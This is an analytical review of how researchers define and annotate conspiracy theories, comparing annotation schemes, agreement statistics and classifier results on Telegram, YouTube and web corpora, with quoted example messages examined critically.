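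Requiring endorsement wouldn't exclude the Justice Department's announcement, because the department stands by its accusation. Requiring secrecy probably wouldn't either, since imitation domains are meant to deceive. Annotators could exclude it by checking whether the accusation is well supported, but that would require outside evidence, which a structural definition is supposed to make unnecessary. Another option is to keep the rule and rename the category "conspiratorial explanation", in Napolitano and Reuter's neutral sense. That label would fit the announcement without implying that the department was spreading disinformation.

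## Which parts are necessary: secrecy, two groups, a call to action?

Campana Piva and colleagues include secrecy and a coming catastrophe in their definition, but their annotation threshold requires neither, so they could count the Justice Department's announcement as conspiratorial. To test whether a part is necessary, one can remove it and see whether the remaining claim is still a conspiracy theory, or check whether well-known conspiracy theories have that part.

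### Secrecy

A government could pass a law to expel a minority and announce the date on television. A leaflet warning people about the law would describe a harmful plan, the people behind it, their victims and an approaching catastrophe, and it might urge readers to resist. The leaflet would have every part of the Conspiracy Frame except secrecy, but it wouldn't be a conspiracy theory because nobody would be hiding the plan.

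Douglas and Sutton also treat secrecy as essential. They suggest comparing conspiracy theories with similar beliefs that lack their defining features, such as the belief that people caused an event "openly and negligently".

Most scholars treat secrecy as necessary, but not all do. Of the 107 definitions that Nefes and colleagues collected, 30 don't mention it. Twelve of these mention none of the features in the review, and some may take secrecy for granted. The other 18 mention at least one other feature. One definition in the review, which concerns only vaccines, covers accusations that a group "caused or covered up" harmful reactions, so accusing a clinic of open negligence would meet it.

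A practical reason to leave secrecy out of an annotation threshold is that short messages often don't state it. The secret may also be a motive rather than an action. Immigration is visible to everyone, for example, but believers in the great replacement theory allege that it has a hidden purpose. Similarly, in one of Campana Piva and colleagues' examples of secrecy, the writer claims to reveal the "real reason" for the invasion of the Soviet Union. An annotator who required words such as "secretly" would miss messages like these.

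The threshold could instead allow secrecy to be implied, as it already does for the two groups. Annotators would ask whether the writer alleges something hidden, even without explicit wording. This would exclude the leaflet about the expulsion law. It would also require more guesswork, because a suspicious annotator could read a hidden motive into almost any complaint about politicians.

### Two examples from the guideline

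Campana Piva and colleagues' guideline for annotators gives two example sentences for a plan, one of which is "Public schools indoctrinate our children with marxist doctrine." In it, the schools are to blame and the children are the victims, so it meets the threshold by itself. But it contains no claim that anyone is hiding anything, and a parent who had read the syllabus and disliked it could have written it.

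The sentence could also express a conspiracy theory. The University of Oslo lists communist control of key institutions among the far right's more widespread conspiracy theories. Theories like this often become "subversion mythologies", in which an enemy outside the country works with allies inside it to undermine the social order. A reader who knows these theories may see the schools as the enemy's allies. Because the sentence fits both interpretations, an annotator who chooses this one is relying on knowledge of the channel or its readers.

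The other example is "Yesterday, a white man was assaulted by a group of non-white invaders." This describes a crime in which the attackers may have acted together, but nothing suggests a secret agreement or any aim beyond the assault. Without the words "non-white invaders", the sentence could come from a police report. The word "invaders" makes the assault part of an invasion, and a reader familiar with the great replacement theory may assume that somebody organised the invasion. Diab and colleagues' rules would accept a clear allusion to a known theory, but the Conspiracy Frame's threshold requires an identifiable plan, which this sentence doesn't contain.

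Campana Piva and colleagues may have had in mind longer messages whose context implied secrecy. But annotators rely on examples, and from these they could learn to treat any harm one group does to another as a plan. Two of the four conspiratorial examples in the researchers' few-shot prompt also have no words marked as secret. To this extent, the rule has widened from conspiracy theories to stories in which a hostile group harms "us". Other researchers could measure this shift by finding messages in the released annotations that are labelled conspiratorial but have no secret span, and checking whether they imply secrecy.

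### Who "we" and "they" are

In the Conspiracy Frame, the out-group carries out the plan and the in-group suffers from it. Korenčić, Chulvi and colleagues (2024) use these terms differently in *What Distinguishes Conspiracy from Critical Narratives?*, in their rules for labelling Telegram messages about COVID-19. In their scheme, one sign of a conspiratorial message is that it divides people into an in-group that knows the truth and an out-group, society at large, that remains ignorant.

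Suppose someone writes that the elites are poisoning everybody and the sheep are queuing up for it. In the Conspiracy Frame, the elites are the out-group, and the sheep belong to the in-group because the plan harms them. For Korenčić and colleagues, the sheep are the out-group and the in-group is the people who have seen through the plot. The researchers place the elites in neither group and label them "agents", with separate labels for victims, for "campaigners" who expose the plot and for "facilitators" who help the agents, knowingly or not.

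Korenčić and colleagues describe Holur and colleagues' "insiders" as familiar or pleasant and their "outsiders" as the opposite. By that standard, a trusted herbal remedy could be an insider and a vaccine an outsider, though neither is a group of people.

Researchers therefore can't simply combine data from these schemes. A count of hostile remarks about the out-group would measure hatred of the supposed plotters in one corpus and contempt for people seen as gullible in another. One theory can contain both attitudes. Douglas and Sutton observe that conspiracy theories may blame the public for failing to see through the lies, even though the public is also the victim.

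Korenčić and colleagues warn that a message that mentions a "them" is not necessarily conspiratorial. People who complain that their opponents refuse to listen also divide society into two groups. The researchers consider this typical of critical thinking, whereas conspiracy theories present the other group as an enemy. The assault example shows the limits of this test, since invaders are enemies whether or not anyone is plotting.

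### The case for two groups

Research on belief provides some support for including two opposed groups in a definition. In *Belief in conspiracy theories* (2018), van Prooijen and Douglas list four basic principles, one of which is that these beliefs are closely associated with the motives behind conflict between groups. Authoritarianism is one trait connected with both, according to *The motivations and reputational consequences of spreading conspiracy theories*. Douglas and Sutton mention another, collective narcissism, which is an inflated view of one's own group and a feeling that it is undervalued or under threat. People with this attitude are more likely to believe conspiracy theories.

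These findings describe believers, and they partly depend on which theories researchers ask about. A study of antisemitic theories, for example, is likely to find hostility towards Jews. Douglas and Sutton knew of no study that had systematically added or removed the defining features of conspiracy theories to see which ones matter. They predicted that beliefs that don't accuse an out-group of a malevolent plot would cause less hostility.

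Koper (2023), in *Political thinking and rhetoric in conspiracy theories*, analysed six theories: two antisemitic, two about the assassination of President John F. Kennedy and two about COVID-19 vaccines. In five of them, a threatening out-group has wronged an in-group that now needs redress or revenge. In *The International Jew*, the carmaker Henry Ford presents gentiles as the victims of Jews. The lawyer Mark Lane's books on the Kennedy assassination present the American people as the victims of political leaders and the mass media. Koper chose well-known and contrasting cases, so they show how varied such stories can be but not how common they are.

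Two opposed groups are also central to some far-right theories. The University of Oslo describes the "Zionist Occupation Government" theory, in which a Jewish elite holds the most powerful positions and wants to pervert society. In the "Eurabia" theory, Muslims conspire to invade Europe and subjugate its people, with help from European politicians.

### The case against two groups

Josiah Thompson's theory is the exception among Koper's six. Thompson, an academic and private investigator, used eyewitness testimony, photographs and blood spatter to argue that more than one gunman shot Kennedy. He doesn't try to identify the conspirators or explain their motives, so the theory has no clear "them" and no "us". It is still a conspiracy theory under most of the definitions discussed so far. Koper concludes that stories of grievance develop when a theory goes beyond a single event and tries to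 explain politics in general.

This resembles a distinction made by Michael Barkun, a political scientist whose categories the University of Oslo uses. In an "event conspiracy", plotters are responsible for one event, such as Kennedy's death. In a "systemic conspiracy", they want to control a country, a region or the world. Two opposed populations are a natural part of systemic conspiracy theories but not of event conspiracy theories.

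The theories that the moon landing was faked, that the earth is flat, and that the government is hiding alien spacecraft all allege deception but not necessarily any other harm. Defenders of the Conspiracy Frame could reply that the deceived public is the in-group. But if deception is enough, nearly every secret plot has victims, and requiring a harmed in-group excludes very little. If it isn't enough, the requirement excludes some of the best-known conspiracy theories, including the moon hoax, one of the first examples in Douglas and Sutton's article.

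Theories about the murder of one person, such as Princess Diana, also fit poorly with a definition that requires two groups. PsyCoMark and *Conspiracy theories on Twitter* avoid this problem by allowing the victim to be an individual. A conspiracy needs at least two plotters, so every definition has to include some kind of group as the perpetrator, but it doesn't have to include a group of victims.

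### Populism and hate speech

Populists divide society into an honest people and a corrupt elite, and conspiracy theorists may do the same, as Koper points out. But a populist complaint doesn't need to allege a plot. "The bankers ruined us and kept their bonuses" blames an out-group for an event that harmed an in-group, which meets the Conspiracy Frame's threshold even if the bankers published their bonuses in annual reports.

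Populists and conspiracy theorists may also think differently about ordinary people. Populists typically praise their good sense, but Douglas and Sutton argue that conspiracy theories portray the public as "sinfully easy to manipulate". Annotators would give both kinds of message the same label if their rule required only a harmed people and a guilty elite.

Hate speech attacks people for belonging to a group, such as a race or religion, and often overlaps with conspiracy theories. Campana Piva and colleagues illustrate the two groups with a sentence that accuses "International Jewry" of starting wars in which only white men die. The sentence is hate speech and also alludes to an old conspiracy theory. But the assault example is hostile to non-white people without alleging a plot, and the conspiracy theory that NASA faked the moon landing doesn't attack a race or religion.

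Software trained on labels that mix these cases could learn to recognise ethnic hostility instead of allegations of conspiracy. A researcher using it to measure how common conspiracy theories are would then overcount them, because the total would include racist crime reports. The error may not matter to a moderator who would remove both kinds of message anyway.

### The call to action and the coming catastrophe

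The six recurring features that Nefes and colleagues found in academic definitions do not include a catastrophe or a call to action. Theories about past events, such as the claim that the 1969 moon landing was faked, often have little need for either, because nobody can now prevent the alleged plot.

Calls to action also appear in messages that allege no plot. Korenčić and colleagues quote a Spanish message that tells readers vaccination is voluntary, advises them to record any superior who orders them to get vaccinated, and ends with "RESIST". The message belongs to the critical category because the writer doesn't mention anyone with a hidden agenda.

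A call to action may even make a message seem more conspiratorial than it is. In one of Campana Piva and colleagues' prompt examples, the writer praises Texans' resilience and invites white men and women to reach out to a community. The model answer marks "racial demographic challenges" as the plan, on the grounds that the message portrays demographic change as an intentional threat. But it marks no out-group or secret, and "challenges" doesn't imply that anybody intended them. The other marked words concern white people and their ability to come together. Under the researchers' own rule, such non-core elements are not enough to make a message conspiratorial.

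The call to action is more useful for studying what conspiracy theorists want from their audience. In Koper's texts, Lane wants ordinary Americans to stop trusting the authorities and work out the truth for themselves. The psychiatrist and alternative-health influencer Kelly Brogan encourages followers to buy products and services, as Alex Jones does. Other believers turn to violence, which they can regard as resistance if they think secret traitors have occupied their country. According to the University of Oslo, the perpetrator of the 22 July 2011 attacks in Norway chose his targets because he saw them as "treacherous enemies within".

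A label for calls to action could therefore help researchers find messages that encourage dangerous behaviour, and a predicted catastrophe may explain why a writer considers action urgent. But neither helps much in deciding whether a message contains a conspiracy theory.

### Eight claims under four rules

The table applies four rules to eight short claims, each judged by itself. Two are the Conspiracy Frame's full definition and its annotation threshold. The third is Pigden's minimal definition, which requires only that a group have a secret plan to influence events. The fourth is Douglas and Sutton's social-scientific definition, which adds that the plot must concern the public but not be public knowledge.

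| Claim | Full definition | Threshold | Minimal definition | Social-scientific definition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elites are secretly replacing native Europeans, who will die out unless we stop them | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Public schools indoctrinate our children with Marxism | No | Yes | No | No |
| A group of non-white invaders assaulted a white man | No | Yes | No | No |
| NASA secretly faked the moon landing | No | Only if deception counts as harm | Yes | Yes |
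| Intelligence agents murdered an official and staged it as suicide | No | Only if the official represents "us" | Yes | Yes |
| Donald Trump and an insider are secretly working outside the law to save the country | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Anna's friends are secretly planning her birthday party | No | No | Yes | No |
| Al-Qaeda secretly planned the attacks of 11 September 2001 | No | Yes | Yes | No |

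Only the claim about replacement satisfies all four rules. Pigden's definition and Douglas and Sutton's give different results for only two claims, those about the birthday party and al-Qaeda.

The threshold is the only rule that accepts the claims about schools and the assault, but it does not clearly cover the moon landing or the murdered official, which both academic definitions accept. A stricter threshold might exclude the assault but would also exclude the moon landing, and a looser one that accepted the moon landing would also accept the assault. To match the academic definitions more closely, the threshold would have to require secrecy and stop requiring a group of victims.

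The claim about Trump is the benign half of the QAnon theory. Both academic definitions allow benign plots, but both of the Conspiracy Frame's rules exclude the claim because the plot harms no in-group. This matters less in practice than the table suggests, because annotators can identify an out-group when a QAnon message also mentions the Satanic cabal.

Only Pigden's definition covers the birthday party, because it requires neither harm nor public interest. Its defenders could exclude the party by also requiring a wrongful purpose, without changing their verdict on coups or assassinations.

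Academic definitions differ on whether the claim that al-Qaeda plotted the 9/11 attacks is a conspiracy theory. Douglas and Sutton exclude it because the public already accepts that the plot happened. The minimal definition includes it, which makes even the members of the official 9/11 Commission conspiracy theorists. *What Is a Conspiracy Theory?* explains that opponents of the minimal definition consider this result absurd.

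The Conspiracy Frame's full definition excludes the claim that al-Qaeda secretly planned the September 11 attacks only because it is too late to prevent them. If an intelligence officer had warned in August 2001 that al-Qaeda was secretly preparing to kill thousands of Americans, the warning would have met the definition, because it would have described a secret plan, an evil group, its victims and a catastrophe to prevent.

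## Can conspiracy claims be separated from ordinary political accusation?

Political opponents regularly accuse each other of harming the public, and sometimes of lying about why. A rule that requires only a guilty group and a harmed one, such as the Conspiracy Frame's threshold, will label many of these accusations as conspiracy theories. In the main attempt to separate the two, Korenčić and colleagues divided messages that opposed official COVID-19 policy into conspiratorial ones, which suggest a hidden plan, and critical ones, which don't.

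### Two kinds of opposition

The XAI-DisInfodemics corpus contains 5,000 English and 5,000 Spanish Telegram messages. To find channels, one researcher joined social networks popular with conspiracy theorists, collected links to Telegram, and followed links from channel to channel until no new ones turned up, which produced 2,273 channels. The team removed duplicates and very short messages, ranked the rest by length and channel activity, and worked down the ranking by hand to select messages about COVID-19.

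A message counted as conspiratorial if it met any one of several criteria. The researchers say there are five but number only four:

- A small, malevolent group is behind the pandemic or the response to it and has a hidden plan. This includes claims that the vaccine is a deliberate poison, and messages that "join the dots" between unrelated facts.
- The pandemic isn't real, and the conspirators are promoting a false version of reality.
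- People who publicly deny or mock the conspiracy theory are in on the plot.
- Society consists of those who know the truth and an ignorant, manipulated majority.

A message counted as critical if it did any of the following:

- It questioned the vaccination strategy or the vaccines' effectiveness, using what the writer considered evidence.
- It linked the vaccine to side effects without suggesting that anyone intended them.
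- It asked about the vaccine's possible effects on health.
- It supported refusing the vaccine, or complained about how people who refused were treated.

The third critical criterion relies on context. Asking about side effects isn't opposition in itself, but the researchers assumed that people who asked in these channels wanted a different answer from the one a health centre would give.

Korenčić and colleagues say the central difference is that critical messages emphasise impersonal, systemic causes, while conspiratorial messages focus on the agency of a secret group. One of their own examples of a critical message doesn't fit this description well. It is about a hospital dismissing staff who refuse vaccination, and the annotators marked Anthony Fauci, then the White House's chief medical adviser, as one of those responsible. The cause here isn't impersonal, since named officials are deliberately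 pursuing a policy, but they are doing it openly and the writer doesn't say that they want to hurt anyone. In practice, the test seems to depend more on secrecy and malice than on whether the cause is a person or a system.

A few words can change a message's label from critical to conspiratorial. PAN's *Oppositional thinking analysis*, the web page for a competition that used the corpus, gives an example of a conspiratorial message. The writer calls vaccination quackery and says it is slowly killing and injuring the next generation, "just as the Clintons and other Moloch worshippers want". Without that last clause, the writer would be making a harsh, unsupported claim about side effects without saying that anybody intended them, so the message would probably count as critical.

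### How well people and classifiers applied the distinction

Three expert linguists labelled every message in each language. They worked independently for about five months and met weekly to discuss disagreements. A majority vote decided the final label. The table compares their agreement with the performance of the best classifier for each language, a fine-tuned DeBERTa model for English and a BERT model for Spanish.

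| | English: conspiratorial | English: critical | Spanish: conspiratorial | Spanish: critical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.79 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| Raw agreement | 91.4% | 80.3% | 90.9% | 84.9% |
| F1, one annotator against another | 0.82 | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.91 |
| F1, one annotator against the majority | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| F1, best classifier | 0.88 | 0.94 | 0.80 | 0.89 |

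The low alpha for critical messages in English reflects annotators' trouble recognising criticism more than trouble telling it from conspiracy. Annotators answered two questions about each message, whether it was conspiratorial and whether it was critical, and could answer no to both. If one annotator called a message critical and another called it conspiratorial, they disagreed on both questions. Annotators disagreed about conspiracy in at most 8.6% of comparisons, so this can't have happened more often than that. They disagreed about criticism in 19.7%. In at least 11% of comparisons, then, one annotator considered the message critical and the other considered it neither.

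The English classifier matched the majority label better than one annotator typically matched another. It was trained on majority labels, which reduce the effect of individual annotators' quirks, so this result doesn't mean it labels more accurately than the annotators.

The classifiers' mistakes matter more to critics than their average scores. In a typical test on 1,000 English messages, the classifier flagged about 337 as conspiratorial, but 35 of those were critical, so about one flag in ten was wrong. In Spanish, 61 of the 345 flagged messages were critical, or about one in six. The classifiers also missed 43 conspiratorial messages in English and 81 in Spanish, which Korenčić and colleagues attribute to subtle and indirect wording.

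These proportions depend on the share of messages that are conspiratorial, which is about a third in the corpus. If a moderator ran the English classifier on 50 conspiratorial and 950 critical messages, at the same error rates it would correctly flag 44 messages and wrongly flag 51. More than half of the flagged messages would therefore be ordinary criticism.

The corpus also leaves out messages that were neither conspiratorial nor critical, 767 in English and 360 in Spanish. A classifier trained on the remainder would label every message as either conspiratorial or critical, even a request for a plumber's phone number. Anyone using it on unfiltered messages would first need another program to find those that express opposition.

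### Roles and conflict between groups

Two linguists per language then marked six roles in both kinds of message: agents, facilitators, campaigners, victims, objectives and negative effects. In a critical message, the agents and facilitators might be health officials and the hospitals that carry out their instructions, rather than plotters and their helpers. The campaigners in such a message are people who oppose or disobey the officials.

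Agreement on the spans was modest for the first 300 messages, with a gamma of 0.43, and rose to 0.61 after two revisions of the guidelines. The final gamma was 0.72, but by then the annotators had discussed and relabelled the worst messages in any batch that scored below 0.6.

Critical messages contain more marked objectives than conspiratorial ones (1,458 to 615 in English and 599 to 23 in Spanish), even though conspiracy theories are about what the plotters want. Critics can quote the aims that health authorities announce, whereas a believer may leave readers to infer the plotters' aim. The researchers also kept only spans that both annotators had given the same label, so the final data omit any objectives they disagreed about. Either way, the intent that is supposed to make a message conspiratorial is often missing from the marked words.

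Korenčić and colleagues were particularly interested in conflict between groups. They measured it by checking whether a message mentioned facilitators and campaigners, because these groups can confront each other in real life while the supposed plotters stay hidden. The table combines the results for both languages.

| Groups mentioned | Conspiratorial messages | Critical messages |
|---|---|---|
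| Both | 17.77% | 9.46% |
| Facilitators only | 17.47% | 12.27% |
| Campaigners only | 30.63% | 34.34% |
| Neither | 34.11% | 43.91% |

Conspiratorial messages were nearly twice as likely as critical ones to mention both sides of the conflict, a difference far too large to be due to chance. It is much less useful for judging a single message. Because the corpus has more critical messages overall, about 631 conspiratorial and 610 critical messages mention both sides, so a message in the corpus that does so is about equally likely to be either kind.

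The finding is also partly circular, because some of the extra conflict in conspiratorial messages follows from how the guidelines define them. Annotators could label a message conspiratorial because it accused doubters of collaborating with the plotters, which makes those doubters facilitators. They could also apply the label because a message set people who know the truth against everyone else, and people who know and expose the truth are campaigners. The guidelines also list portraying opponents as an enemy as a sign of a conspiracy theory.

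Message length may explain more of the difference. The English conspiratorial messages have about nine marked spans each, and the critical ones have about four. If the conspiratorial messages are longer, they have more opportunities to mention both groups, and the comparison doesn't adjust for this.

The researchers also found more angry and violent words in conspiratorial messages. They counted angry words with a standard dictionary. For violent words, they had ChatGPT suggest terms from 1,000 messages per language, which two experts checked. The differences were statistically significant but moderate. The test statistics imply that a randomly chosen conspiratorial message would have a higher proportion of angry words than a randomly chosen critical one about 64% of the time in English and 59% in Spanish, counting ties as half. No difference would give 50%. The criteria also contribute to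 these differences, because a message that calls the vaccine a murder weapon is conspiratorial by the first criterion and violent by its vocabulary.

### The 2024 competition and later tests

PAN, a series of competitions in text analysis, used the corpus in 2024. Teams received 4,000 labelled messages in each language and had to classify another 1,000. The organisers ranked them by the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which uses all four possible outcomes:

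MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

TP and TN are the numbers of conspiratorial and critical messages, respectively, that the program labels correctly. FP is the number of critical messages it flags as conspiratorial, and FN is the number of conspiratorial messages it misses. A perfect program scores 1, and random guessing scores about 0. A program that gives every message the same label also scores 0, however common that label is.

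Eighty-two teams took part. The best English entry, from the team IUCL, reached an MCC of 0.839, compared with 0.796 for the organisers' BERT baseline. Judging by its scores on PAN's results page, it wrongly flagged 38 critical messages and missed 35 conspiratorial ones. The best Spanish entry, a fine-tuned GPT-3.5, reached 0.743, wrongly flagging 44 critical messages and missing 74 conspiratorial ones. The competition improved on the baselines, but the best English program still wrongly flagged about as many critical messages as the DeBERTa classifier had in the original study.

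Some of the weaker entries are more informative because they show that much of the distinction can be made from vocabulary alone. In their overview of the competition, Korenčić and colleagues report that older classifiers based mainly on the frequency of words and short phrases, which barely represent who did what to whom, averaged 0.708 in English and 0.581 in Spanish. Such classifiers would be more useful for other subjects if they relied on general words like "agenda" and "puppets" than if they relied on words specific to COVID-19. One team's classifier did better after the team replaced names with general categories such as "person", which suggests that at least the names of familiar villains weren't essential.

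Finding the six roles was harder. The best entries reached an F1 of 0.63 in English and 0.61 in Spanish, scored by how far their spans overlapped with the annotators'. The winning team processed each sentence separately, so most clues to a role seem to lie close to it. But a reader may need the whole message to decide whether the agents are hiding something.

*A Counterfactual Graph Approach to Oppositional Narrative Analysis* (Revilla, Fernández-de-Retana and colleagues, 2026) describes a later program that identifies people, organisations and other entities in a message, links them in a network and classifies the network. The program then looks for the smallest set of entities that still produces the same classification, and on average it could discard about three quarters of the entities. The paper reports an MCC of 0.840 on the English messages and an average F1 of 0.93, but its scores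 for the two categories, 0.895 and 0.945, average 0.92, the same as IUCL's. Accuracy on this corpus had therefore barely changed in two years.

All these programs were tested on the same topic they were trained on. Korenčić and colleagues call their scheme topic-agnostic and suggest trying it on climate change, but their criteria for critical texts are mostly about vaccines and would first have to be rewritten. *From Past Outbreaks to Future Threats* (Schlicht, Korenčić and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing transfer, because it studies how to detect conspiracy theories about epidemics when few labelled examples are available. A program that works on a new disease may still fail on elections or immigration, where the alleged conspirators, complaints and vocabulary are different.

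### Population replacement and ordinary opposition to immigration

Immigration is a useful second case because many people oppose it without believing that anyone is plotting to replace the native population. *Linguistic Markers of Population Replacement Conspiracy Theories in YouTube Immigration Discourse*, by Marino, Bassi and Vieira, compares opposition with and without this belief in 71,137 comments on 15 YouTube videos. GPT-4o sorted the comments by their attitude to immigration, and another language model, DeepSeek-V3, classified them by whether they contained a replacement theory. This gave 4,905 anti-immigration comments with such a theory and 32,625 without one.

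The researchers then used LIWC, a program that counts words in categories such as religion, anger and family. They treated a difference as meaningful if the two averages were at least 0.2 standard deviations apart. Only four measures met this standard:

| Measure | With a replacement theory | Without one | Difference in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Religious words | 1.27% | 0.59% | 0.25 |
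| Words about power | 3.62% | 2.56% | 0.23 |
| Words about conflict | 0.85% | 0.44% | 0.22 |
| Positive tone (score) | 30.7 | 39.3 | −0.21 |

Marino and colleagues describe the result as an 89.7% linguistic overlap, meaning that 89.7% of the measures showed no meaningful difference, not that the comments shared 89.7% of their words or ideas. Word counts also can't show who is accusing whom. "The elites are importing voters" and "The elites ignore voters" would get similar scores, although only the first suggests a plot. The study is good evidence that the two kinds of comment sound alike, but not that they make similar claims.

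Even the four differences are hard to interpret, because DeepSeek's instructions listed "invasion", "replacement", "remigration" and stories of demographic warfare as signs of a replacement theory. Comments selected partly for talk of invasion will contain more words about conflict. The instructions also named the Eurabia theory, which is about Muslims, and this may have raised the count of religious words.

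Some comments the researchers quote as examples of conspiratorial language contain no plot. One contains the phrase "aggressively defending our borders from invaders", and another the claim that illegal immigrants have destroyed most of Europe. Both are hostile, but neither contains a claim that anyone planned the immigration. The example of an assault by "non-white invaders" in The Conspiracy Frame's guideline has the same problem.

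DeepSeek's labels matched those of human experts on 94.5% of 500 test comments, half of which contained a replacement theory. In the full collection, it flagged only 7% of comments as containing one. If it wrongly flagged 5.5% of the comments without a replacement theory, more than 3,600 of the 5,221 comments it flagged would be false alarms. The actual false-alarm rate may be lower, since the test comments may have been harder than average. Marino and colleagues warn against using their findings to judge individual comments, and say that moderation based only on automatic detection could remove legitimate opinions.

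### A complaint about unequal treatment

People often complain that the authorities are strict with one group and lenient with another. Campana Piva and colleagues include such a complaint among the conspiratorial examples in their prompt for language models. In it, a channel's owner quotes a news report that courts will sit for 24 hours to speed up the sentencing of far-right rioters, as part of a government crackdown, and adds, "Funny they can't do the same with illegals."

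According to the model answer, the writer claims that the government "secretly targets far-right activists while protecting illegal immigrants". But the government had announced the crackdown, and the press had reported it. The writer is certainly accusing somebody of a double standard, and uses "funny" to hint that the official excuse for it is false. Readers can only guess whether the writer is also alleging secret protection. The writer could just as well believe that politicians are cowardly, fear bad publicity or care more about riots than about immigration law.

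The marked spans don't support the stronger reading. The model answer marks "they can't do the same with illegals" as the secret and almost the same words as part of the plan, but nothing in them refers to concealment. The in-group is "far-Right riots", which is an event, not a group of people, and there is no out-group. The answer also marks the announced crackdown as a plan, so the example could teach a model that any government policy a writer resents is a plot.

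Someone on the other side of politics might make the same complaint by quoting a report about courts rushing to sentence climate protesters and adding, "Funny they can't do the same with polluters." Few readers would call this a conspiracy theory. Both messages would probably count as critical under Korenčić and colleagues' rules, because they complain of unfair treatment without alluding to a group with a hidden agenda. Annotators who know that the first message comes from a far-right channel may read more into it. They may be right about the writer, but they would be labelling the channel, which labelling by content was meant to avoid.

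### From error to concealed intent

Linguists use minimal pairs, sentences that differ in a single respect, to find out which difference matters. The following five sentences concern an imaginary council that decided to supply a town with river water, which made people ill. The accusation against the council gets worse with each sentence.

| Accusation | Sentence | Korenčić and colleagues' test | Conspiracy Frame's threshold |
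|---|---|---|---|
| Error | The council trusted a faulty test, and its river water made us ill. | Critical | Yes, if an honest mistake counts as fault |
| Negligence | The council didn't bother to test the river water, and it made us ill. | Critical | Yes |
| Known risk | The council knew the river water was unsafe but used it to save money, and it made us ill. | Unclear | Yes |
| Cover-up | The council knew the river water was unsafe, hid the tests to save money, and it made us ill. | Probably conspiratorial | Yes |
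| Concealed intent | The council used river water to make us ill and drive us out, and hid the tests. | Conspiratorial | Yes |

The threshold accepts at least four of the five sentences because it requires only a harmful event and someone to blame. Korenčić and colleagues' test separates the first two from the last, which is an improvement because most complaints about public policy are about error or negligence.

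The third sentence is difficult because knowing about a harm is different from wanting it. The council doesn't want anyone to be ill and may not have hidden anything. But one of the corpus's examples of a conspiratorial message begins by saying that Pfizer "knew" its vaccine was killing 3% of recipients. It also mentions a "poison death jab" and games played by the media and government, which makes the label easier to justify. A Spanish example is harder to label. It says that vaccines are doing a lot of damage, describes a heart attack the day after an injection, and adds that health staff know about it. The researchers use it to illustrate the accusation that people who deny a conspiracy are part of it, although the quoted words mention neither a denial nor a plan. An annotator has to decide whether the staff are plotting, frightened for their jobs or just aware of the risk.

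Claims of silencing are also hard to classify. One of the corpus's critical examples reports that YouTube blocked a well-known doctor after he showed an eye injury that he linked to the vaccine. Campana Piva and colleagues treat such silencing as a sign of secrecy, so the same event could count as evidence of a plot under their scheme and as an ordinary grievance under the corpus's.

The fourth sentence causes the most trouble for any use of the label outside research. It describes a secret, harmful agreement among officials, so under most academic definitions it alleges a conspiracy, but a local journalist might also discover such an agreement. Korenčić and colleagues argue that critical messages express disagreements that a society can deal with through its institutions, while conspiracy theories call the whole system into question. By that standard, the fourth sentence is a critical message,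 because auditors could find the tests, a court could punish the officials and voters could remove them. However, their labelling criteria are based on a hidden plan, not on whether existing institutions could handle the accusation.

Real posts are also seldom this clear. A resident might just write, "Funny that the council's own offices have bottled water." This could imply negligence, a cover-up or a plan to poison the town. Annotators can't ask the writer which was meant, and a classifier will label the post despite the ambiguity.

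### Moderation and free speech

Sceptics see the overlap as a reason not to apply the label at all. Accusing opponents of hidden motives is normal politics. Opposition parties say that a tax cut is really a reward for donors, and ministers say that a strike is really an attempt to bring down the government. Some of these accusations are true, and the accuser often can't prove them at first because the accused hold the documents. Pigden and Coady object that politicians use "conspiracy theory" to dismiss accusations without examining them. Automatic labelling could do the same to thousands of messages at once.

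Korenčić and colleagues share the worry about censorship, but they see it as a reason to separate conspiracy claims from criticism. Platforms and researchers already use conspiracy detectors, and a detector that has not been trained to recognise criticism may label all opposition as conspiratorial.

They also think that mislabelling could create conspiracy theorists. Their overview of the competition explains this with social identity theory, which holds that people base part of their self-image on the groups they belong to. Someone wrongly called a conspiracy theorist loses standing, and may try to recover it by joining people who offer support, such as actual conspiracy theorists. This is plausible but untested. They cite a study which found that contact with conspiracy theorists was the best predictor of joining their communities, but that finding can't show that a false label leads people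 to seek contact.

The reply is a good argument for having a critical category wherever detectors are in use, but it does less for the people the sceptics most want to protect. Under the new scheme, a resident's message saying that the council made a mistake would count as critical, but a message correctly saying that the council hid the tests might still count as conspiratorial. If platforms removed conspiratorial messages, people who suspected officials of lying would have a reason to accuse them of incompetence instead.

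Korenčić and colleagues suggest using the classifier to correct other detectors, by clearing messages that it labels critical or sending them to a human. At the error rates in their English tests, it would correctly label about 95% of critical messages, but would also clear about one in eight conspiratorial ones. This use is much safer for critics than letting the classifier delete messages, though it doesn't help critics whose messages the classifier labels conspiratorial.

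Such a critic would at least need to know why their message was flagged. Revilla and colleagues argue that without an explanation from the system, the writer has no basis for an appeal. Their program can list the entities that led to its verdict, such as "the council" and "the tests". The resident would still have to guess whether the program flagged the message because of the claim that the council hid the tests or because of a suspicion that it meant to poison the town.

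## Do trained readers agree on what counts?

Annotators may label the remark about bottled water differently because their rules don't cover hints, or because the remark supports more than one reading. Researchers who find low agreement face the same uncertainty. Some decide that their definition was too loose and rewrite it, while others decide that the category depends on the reader, so no rule will make everyone agree. Sandra Kübler and Michelle Seelig worked on two studies that lean toward different explanations.

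### Re-annotating the LOCO corpus

LOCO contains 23,937 documents from conspiracy websites and 72,806 from mainstream ones. Its creators found both sets by searching Google for the same topics, such as "Sandy Hook" and "Pizzagate". They checked 60 documents from each set and judged that 85% of the conspiracy documents and 92% of the mainstream ones had the right label.

In *How “Loco” is the LOCO Corpus?* (2022), Mompelat, Tian and colleagues tested those labels more thoroughly. Five students read 40 documents about the 2012 mass shooting at Sandy Hook, an American school, which some people claimed the government had staged. Half the documents came from the conspiracy part of the corpus and half from the other part. The students used a definition of conspiracy belief as the belief that an organisation acts covertly for a malevolent end. Their agreement on the conspiracy half, measured by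 kappa, was only 0.47.

One disputed article attacked a lawsuit that victims' families had brought against a gun manufacturer. It asked leading questions and mentioned an "agenda", but alleged no plot. Another reported that 35 homes near the school had been transferred for no money on Christmas Day 2009. Property records did show these transfers, but only because the computer system lacked some information. The article hinted at a plot without expressing belief in one.

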